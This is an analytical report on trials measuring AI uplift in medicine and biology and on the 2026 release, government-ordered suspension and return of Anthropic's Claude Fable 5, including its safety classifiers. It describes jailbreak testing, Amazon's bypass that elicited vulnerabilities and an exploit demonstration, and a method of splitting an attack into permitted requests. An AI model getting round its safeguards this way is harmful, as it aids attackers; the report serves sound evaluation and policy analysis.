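The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and no repeat of its design with a 2026 model seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The most similar later trial compared DeepSeek v3 and r1 with search engines. It aimed to recruit 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025, according to a registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2025), but its results don't seem to be public. Kopka and Feufel (2026) tested ten models, some as recent as GPT-5.2 Thinking, on cases from real patients. Their study didn't involve users, and they left the effect on people's decisions to future studies.

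Newer models know more medicine, but lack of knowledge was not the main problem in 2024. Newer models may well also be better at asking questions and explaining answers, and some evidence suggests this would help. In Kopka, Wang and colleagues' *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, a good symptom-checking app raised the share of correct decisions about seeking care from 53.2% to 64.5%. With an LLM, the share barely changed, going from 54.8% to 54.2%.

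Google tested question-asking on a much larger scale. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of an AI built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their lists were on average about 28% more accurate. A list counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was among its first five entries. Clinicians who read the same conversations did worse than the AI, but they couldn't ask questions of their own.

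This is good evidence that an AI can get the necessary details from people who are actually ill. But only 1,228 participants (9%) reported a clinician's diagnosis that the researchers could use as a check. The accuracy figures also cover only the AI's list, not whether users understood it or sought the right care, which is where the Oxford participants' performance fell the most.

Trained users can benefit a great deal from AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without an LLM. Students with the LLM were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The students probably knew which details to give the LLM and which of its suggestions to dismiss. A developer could reasonably use such a result to support looser limits for medical professionals, but it provides little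 evidence about other users.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Trials of misuse measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. Until recently, trials in a real biology laboratory had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025.

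The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, all participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

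The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Researchers express uplift as a risk ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it:

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

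The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but a modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

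Experts and people with a strong record in forecasting had expected many more participants to complete the core tasks, predicting 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group. Participants with AI often got wrong answers that they couldn't recognise as wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Results are very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on written and programming tasks relevant to biological weapons. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on some tests they beat experts. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, as in the Oxford trial. The study was small, with 10 participants from outside science and 47 with a scientific or technical background. But the difference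 from the laboratory results is large enough to suggest that how well someone answers questions about an experiment is a poor guide to whether they can carry it out.

### Opposite questions

The medical trial tested whether ordinary people can benefit safely from a model, and the biology trial tested whether someone with bad intentions would gain from one. If users fail to get good information from a chatbot, that is a bad result in medicine but a reassuring one in weapons research.

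The two kinds of trial therefore need opposite pass rules. The FDA's label studies require the lower end of the confidence interval to reach a target, whereas a trial of uplift should require the upper end to stay below a ceiling that the developer sets in advance. Without a ceiling, a developer could run a tiny trial, find no significant difference and call the model safe.

Suppose a developer had decided to keep its biology filter unless a trial ruled out a doubling of novices' success rate. The upper end of Active Site's interval was 2.62, so the developer would have kept the filter. If it had only required ruling out a tripling, the same data would have justified removing the filter. The right threshold depends on how much damage a success would do, which a trial doesn't measure.

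A low ceiling is expensive to test when few people succeed. If p is the success rate without AI, and AI in truth makes no difference, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling is roughly

n = 2 × (1 − p)/p × ((1.96 + 0.84)/ln 2)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With p at 6.6%, n is about 460, six times the size of Active Site's groups. Trials of easier tasks would need fewer people but would provide less evidence about whether a novice could complete the difficult ones.

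Changes that make a chatbot more helpful to patients could also make it more helpful to attackers. If it starts asking confused users for details they left out, it will probably give a novice in a laboratory better help too. A developer that relies on a finding of low uplift should therefore repeat the test after changing how the model interacts with people, even if the change adds no biological knowledge.

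### How far the results can be trusted

The most obvious weakness of the biology trial is its small numbers. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They respond that progress through intermediate steps gives more information than final success. That is true, but getting further doesn't mean finishing. They also relaxed the success criterion for one core task after the trial had ended. Because they didn't yet know who had been in which group, the change can't have been meant to favour a particular result, but it shows how hard it is to set targets for a kind of trial nobody has run before.

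The Oxford trial had many participants but only ten scenarios, all involving fairly common conditions. The participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it better, or might panic. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they suggest moving to more realistic settings once models do well on the invented cases. That order makes sense for a trial, but millions of people already ask chatbots about real symptoms.

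Volunteers are an even less certain substitute for attackers. The volunteers had eight weeks, worked alone and could not study at home, whereas an attacker might work for years, get help from others or already have training. But the trial gave the volunteers an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they did not have to hide anything. Nobody knows whether these differences cancel out. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, whom a model might help more because they can tell when it is wrong. METR (2026), a research group whose staff helped lead the trial, wants researchers to begin piloting trials with experts now, though it expects these trials to be substantially harder to run.

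Trials are also slow, so a finding that a model gives little uplift can be out of date by the time it is published. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The Oxford team also took about six months to post its first results, and the journal version followed ten months later.

METR's answer is to run large trials about twice a year to check the quick tests that developers run on every model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is a small amount for an AI company, and adding another model to a trial is cheap once the participants are there. The internet group's results will also stay useful for longer, because they show what novices can do without AI, which will change much more slowly than the models.

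METR points out that this only works if the developer can tighten its safeguards when a trial turns out badly, and if a few months of extra risk are tolerable until then. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, and to think in advance about which results would trigger their use. The drug regulators that put metaproterenol, diclofenac and codeine back on prescription had no such thresholds.

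### Which restrictions such trials could inform

Limits on medical advice are the best candidates for such trials. A developer could randomly assign users to a chatbot that refuses to suggest a diagnosis or to one that may suggest a diagnosis only after a set of questions, then measure whether they choose the right care. Google's trial shows that a company can compare versions of an AI on thousands of people through an app they already use. In Sayres, Hao and colleagues' *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants preferred a chatbot that asked for context first. Ratings would not be enough, though, because people can like an answer and still act on it wrongly.

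For filters on biology questions, such as Anthropic's, trials can use harmless tasks that require similar skills. These trials could help a developer decide whether to unblock questions about basic laboratory methods, which many legitimate researchers and students ask. They can't justify unblocking the most dangerous questions, because nobody can ethically test those on volunteers from the public.

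None of these trials compared people using filtered models with people using unfiltered ones, which is the comparison that matters most for loosening a restriction. A developer thinking of removing a filter needs to know how much more people achieve without it. Active Site compared unfiltered models with no model at all, and a third group with filtered models would have measured the filter's effect. If the filter made little difference to what novices could do, it would burden legitimate users while providing little protection, at least against novices.

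The Oxford and Active Site trials admitted only adults, so neither provides evidence about age limits. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should rely much less on a reassuring trial, because it couldn't withdraw the model if the next trial had a worrying result.

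## Claude Fable 5: general release, suspension and return

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable AI model, to the public, withdrew it three days later because of a government order, and restored it on 1 July. The company could switch the model off within hours because it ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether the withdrawal was necessary.

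### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Before Fable 5, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks with little human help. Anthropic decided against general release because the model was so much more capable than its predecessor. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the project began with 12 American technology and financial firms and soon added about 40 more US software companies.

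In an announcement that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic said it had to develop safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs before a wider release. It planned to try them on a less dangerous model. Willison found the risks credible and the delay reasonable. But Anthropic didn't set a numerical threshold, such as how long the safeguards would have to withstand expert attackers.

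Vetted access also had problems. In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to access the restricted model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials later approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the longer list had by then damaged officials' trust in Anthropic.

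### What Anthropic released on 9 June

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to vetted Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

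The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers it instead, and the app notifies the user of the change. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

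The case for release depended heavily on these filters, because the model was dangerous without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, describes a test on a part of the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed. Without safeguards, the new model wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Someone who got fully past Fable 5's filters would therefore gain far more than someone who did the same with Opus 4.8.

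### The evidence for release

In most of the tests, people tried to find a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Developers worry much more about universal jailbreaks than task-specific ones, which work for only one job, because an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak for a whole class of harmful behaviour.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
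| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, and sometimes several steps of an attack |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one method, about five more seeking a universal one | One attack on Firefox and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
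| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

No tester had found a universal jailbreak by the time of release. Anthropic also reported in its launch post that the new filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The "over 1,000 hours" of testing that Anthropic cited at launch came from the public bounty, in which participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar filters. This testing is useful evidence, but Anthropic acknowledges three limits in the system card. Part of the filter is specific to each model, participants couldn't automate their attacks through the company's API, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. A criminal with paid access to the model could at least automate attacks through the API.

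The clean record of the private bounty is also weaker than it looks. If nobody succeeds in n independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 2,000 submissions that is 0.15%. At that rate, the chance that someone who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^1000 ≈ 78%

Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic might notice an account that tried 1,000 times. But the sample was too small to rule out that a patient attacker could succeed.

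The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported the most worrying result. Its staff developed a partial jailbreak within hours and extended it over about two more days, though they couldn't reliably complete a long attack. They called the results interim and warned against judging the safeguards' strength by the time taken. They were still testing the model when Anthropic released it.

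Anthropic expected the filters to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not claim they were unbreakable, and it relied on monitoring to catch whatever got through. Neither the launch post nor the system card's cybersecurity chapter gives a threshold the safeguards had to meet before release, or the share of blocked requests that were harmless. The 5% figure counts all sessions with a fallback, and it averages together users who never ask about security or biology and specialists who ask about little else.

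Anthropic's plan for what to do if problems emerged was similarly vague. It promised to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak became public, but gave no deadline. It also didn't say how it would respond to a narrower jailbreak or what finding would lead it to withdraw the model.

### The safety margin

Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

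In a later post on its filters, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit, occur in both professional security testing and real attacks. Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools already find, mostly help defenders. Benign uses include debugging and installing patches. Anthropic designed the filter to block prohibited and high-risk uses, but because of the margin, it also blocks a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones.

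The wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through, for the same reason that lowering a classifier's threshold does. It also protects against jailbreaks, because someone who gets only slightly past the filter will usually get answers that Anthropic would have been fairly comfortable giving. The drawback is that programmers and security staff more often get a weaker model for ordinary work. Anthropic later narrowed the restriction and let Fable 5.1 do some vulnerability discovery that was blocked in Fable 5.

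A wide margin also makes bypasses harder to interpret. The more harmless requests a filter blocks, the easier it is to find a bypass that unlocks something harmless. Outsiders who see the forbidden answer conclude that the safeguards have failed, while the developer concludes that they have mostly worked because the request fell within the margin. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic hadn't published an agreed way to tell whether a bypass meant the safeguards had failed, and it needed one within three days of the release.

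### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Shortly after the release, researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors with at least $13 billion in the company, promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call about something else with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

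An Amazon spokesperson said it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and declined to discuss the conversations. Fortune (2026) could not determine whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the government's request. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

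Administration officials and a source at Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. IAPP reports that a senior official told Politico the administration turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. According to the source at Anthropic, the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details.

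At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a formal order from the Commerce Department in an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence to export something. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

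Officials had concerns beyond the Amazon report. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

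These other worries help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model does not have Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, so a bypass of those filters is no reason to take it away from vetted defenders, but a fear that the wrong organisations had got hold of it could be.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic disputed that the bypass mattered. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if every company had to recall models over narrow jailbreaks, this "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

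Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, the bypass had given the Amazon researchers nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere.

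Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her the Amazon report. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report warranted, and that defenders need models to help in this way. Her judgment carries weight because she read the report, though Anthropic chose to show it to her.

Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Officials were worried about what a bypass might eventually expose, while Anthropic was assessing what this one had exposed so far. The officials' reasoning weakens Anthropic's warning about halting the whole industry, since jailbreaking a weaker model exposes less dangerous capabilities. But security experts generally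 think that every current model can be jailbroken somehow, so requiring filters that nobody can bypass would amount to banning the public release of any model as capable as Mythos.

The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed an experiment that could have narrowed the disagreement. One group would use Fable 5 and the reported bypass to attack unpatched code with a flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models couldn't. Another group would attack the same code using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. If the Fable group did no better, the bypass added little. Like the trial with novices in a biology laboratory, this is a test of uplift. It addresses whether the bypass could produce anything worse than the outputs Haiku could also produce, which Anthropic's comparison left open.

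Anthropic's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work is also questionable, because its later list puts exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block. The demonstration probably did no harm, since Haiku can write one too, but it was still a type of output that the filter was built to stop. The first public statement had mentioned only the vulnerabilities.

Independent lawyers mostly criticised the procedure. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, and urges it to state what would have to change for the threat to end. The order was a type of letter commonly used for computer chips bound for China, but none had been this broad. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground",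 partly because Congress hadn't designed these powers for AI systems that the public uses online. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the export control agency told Congress in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

### The new filter and the return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks reached an impasse by Tuesday. The company then trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the added safety justifies the extra false positives. If the bypass offered nothing new, programmers had more harmless requests flagged for very little extra safety.

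The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That judgment makes the suspension harder to justify, because it covers the filters in place when the government acted. However, Anthropic, the company under review, reported this judgment without test results. The 99% figure also covers only one known technique, and an attacker would look for another.

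Vetted users regained access first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, after his department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would end up with the wrong people. He reserved the right to change the controls again, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a new evaluation of the same risks in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it had gone offline.

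In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. It also offered the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce".

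### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed much of the trouble on the lack of a shared way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

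- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Assessors add up the scores to get a level. If the capability gain is zero, they assign CJS-0 without scoring anything else. They may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it if it seems to understate the danger, for example because the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

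Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same output today provides no gain and rates CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every security scanner detects it.

The rule is sensible, and it gives developers a principled reason to loosen a filter as other tools catch up. But if each company measures capability gain against its competitors' models, one company's lax filter lowers the measured gain for everyone. Others can then loosen their own filters, which lowers it further, without anyone having shown that the newly available abilities are safe.

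Under this scale, the Amazon finding would probably have been CJS-0, since other models could do the same. That would have settled the matter for Anthropic. The government might have objected that the score depends on which other models and tasks the assessor tries, and that the developer shouldn't be the assessor. The developers drafting the scale also have an interest in low scores. A score would have helped in June only if both sides had already agreed who would do the testing and what each level required. Anthropic's posts give more detail on grading a jailbreak than on responding to one. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity.

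### A fast reversal without an agreed trigger

The suspension shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model very quickly. Less than five hours passed between the letter and the shutdown, whereas Australia took almost ten years to return codeine to prescription. This speed was easy to achieve because Anthropic ran the service itself.

The choice of what to withdraw was much cruder, because the concern was about hacking but users also lost Fable 5 for writing, finance and everything else. Glasswing partners lost the tool they were using to fix their software. The order also risked shutting out the UK AI Security Institute, as thezvi noted, while it was still looking for weaknesses in the safeguards. A more proportionate first step would have been to send more cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days while Anthropic and CAISI examined the report. Anthropic could already reroute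 requests this way. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That claim may be self-serving, but it suggests a smaller step could have been enough.

A reversal plan might have made that step automatic. Before release, Anthropic could have committed to widening the filter within a day of any credible report, having an outside body measure the uplift, and withdrawing the model if the severity exceeded a stated level. On Friday morning, officials could then have held Anthropic to those commitments instead of having only its chief executive's opinion that the jailbreak was minor. The plan would not have bound the government, which had its own powers and suspicions about China.

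So the case is better evidence that no one had agreed on what should trigger a reversal than that reversal works. As with the asthma inhaler metaproterenol, the restriction came back because informed people were alarmed, before anyone had documented harm. That can be right when the possible harm is large. But neither Anthropic nor the government has published evidence that anyone misused Fable 5 during its first three days, or that the suspension prevented an attack.

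## Loosening Fable's biology and cybersecurity filters

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, its filters still blocked many harmless requests by design. Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August and the cybersecurity filter in September. The next version of the model, in November, blocked fewer requests still. Over the same months, Anthropic opened Mythos, the less restricted version, to many more vetted users. Anthropic announced how many fewer requests the filters would block, but published much less about how many harmful requests they would miss.

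### The biology change of 7 August

At launch, Fable 5's filter blocked almost all biology questions. Someone who asked what a blood test result meant, or wanted help with biology homework, might get an answer from a weaker model instead. Anthropic updated the filter on 7 August, which cut biology fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

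Anthropic had made the filters so strict at first because its assessments suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Harmful and useful biology are also hard to tell apart. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A person with bad intentions can present a dangerous task as vaccine or drug research.

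The classifier learns from what Anthropic calls a constitution, a set of written rules about what to block and allow. Over several weeks, staff rewrote these rules and described harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, prepared new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and for dual-use research.

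The change mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

### What the 85% figure leaves out

The word "generally" allows for some misses, and Anthropic didn't say how many there were. The number of fallbacks is almost useless for estimating this, because harmful requests are probably a tiny share of the total. Suppose the old filter sent 10,000 biology requests to the weaker model, 50 of them harmful, and the new filter sends 1,500, including all 50. Fallbacks have fallen by 85.0%. If the new filter missed ten of the 50 and nothing else changed, the drop would be 85.1%.

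Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower claim. If blocks on those requests fell by 85% and blocks on professional research stayed the same, total biology-related fallbacks fell by less than 85%.

A filter can block fewer harmless requests because it has become more accurate or because it has become more lenient. Anthropic credits better accuracy, and the rewritten rules make that plausible. But Anthropic's diagram also shows a narrower safety margin, so an attacker who gets slightly past the new filter is closer to dangerous material than before, even if the filter catches every harmful request in an ordinary test. The August announcement includes no results from attempts to jailbreak the new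 filter.

The system card for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, has a section on how much harmful activity the cybersecurity filter catches but no matching section for biology. Anthropic gave the new model the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 and judged the risk of catastrophe from known types of weapon to be low but not negligible. A detailed account of what a biology filter misses would help the people the filter is meant to stop, but a single percentage would help them very little. In July, Anthropic published such a percentage for the cybersecurity bypass that Amazon found, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

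One result in the same card complicates the case for such a strict filter. On a test of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, scored 0.59, while Opus 5, which answers the blocked biology requests, scored 0.55. Human experts averaged 0.22. On an older version of the test, Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56. If the two models were equally close on everything that matters for weapons, sending requests to Opus 5 would add no protection, and the August change would not have reduced safety. But the novice trials showed that answers to questions poorly predict success in a laboratory, and Anthropic maintains that Opus 5 is less capable in biology.

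### Finding flaws without exploiting them

In August, Anthropic had mainly tried to apply its existing policy more accurately. With Fable 5.1, it changed the policy to let users ask the model to find vulnerabilities in software, but not to develop exploits for them.

The permission covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship to customers. Defenders normally have the source code of what they are protecting, while attackers often have only the binary. Access to source code doesn't distinguish defenders from attackers when software is open source, because both can read it.

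The better argument for the change comes from tests that Anthropic ran without safeguards:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a flaw in open-source software | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Used a flaw to take control of the program | 17 cases | 13 cases | 4 cases |
| Wrote a working exploit for part of Firefox | 98.0% | 88.4% | 52.4% |

Anthropic already let anyone use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, and Opus 5 was about as good at it as the stronger models. Allowing Fable 5.1 to do the same therefore gave attackers little they didn't already have. The stronger models were much better than Opus 5 at writing exploits, which is a good reason to keep blocking exploit writing.

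This comparison is much more useful than a count of blocked requests, but it has weaknesses. The first row counts any crash the model can cause, so it doesn't show whether one model finds more serious flaws than another. The argument also assumes that Anthropic was right to let Opus 5 search for flaws, and if that was a mistake, Anthropic has now repeated it with a stronger model.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic did publish evidence about missed harmful requests. It tested the filter on examples of prohibited and high-risk work and reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning they flagged essentially every example. The strength of this evidence depends on how many examples there were and how realistic they were. Even a perfect score on 300 independent examples would be compatible with a true miss rate of 1%, and real attackers disguise their requests.

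Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. In ten sessions, its staff disguised an attack by splitting it into requests that the policy allows, such as a fix for a flaw and a test to confirm that the fix works. Six sessions failed, and the other four produced a working exploit after a less capable model had supplied the critical attacking parts. Another outside firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker that got useful answers to only two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

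Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, but it doesn't report testing this. A test would have been easy to run by giving the same testers the same tasks and only the weaker model. Whether weaker models can match these results also matters for later changes, because each type of request that Anthropic unblocks gives attackers another piece of a plan to work with, and a filter that never receives the whole plan will have trouble stopping them.

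### What the 60% figure counts

In the launch post for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that the new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. It also gives a different measure, saying that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Some of the reduction comes from newly allowing searches for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could have done without making the classifier more accurate.

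The loosened filter still interfered with ordinary work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so differences between their scores mostly reflect the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming benchmark, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The developer paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable lost those five points on tasks unrelated to security.

### Complaints, and the case for starting strict

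Security specialists had objected to the filters from the first day. *Claude Fable 5* (Miller, 2026) reported their worry that the filters would hinder defenders trying to fix flaws before attackers found them, and Enterprise Security Tech described similar doubts about sending defenders' requests to an older model. When Fable 5 came back in July, many users thought it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group soon found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

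Biologists had to wait longer. When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, it told those in biology and chemistry that they would still be limited to its Opus models.

Anthropic replied that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. The blogger thezvi made the same case in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, arguing that users complained about being sent to Opus 5% of the time when the practical alternative was Opus 100% of the time. This seems right, since an accountant got a better model sooner and a virologist who was sent back to Opus was no worse off than before the launch. The argument supports releasing the model with a strict filter, but the later decision to loosen the filter needs its own evidence.

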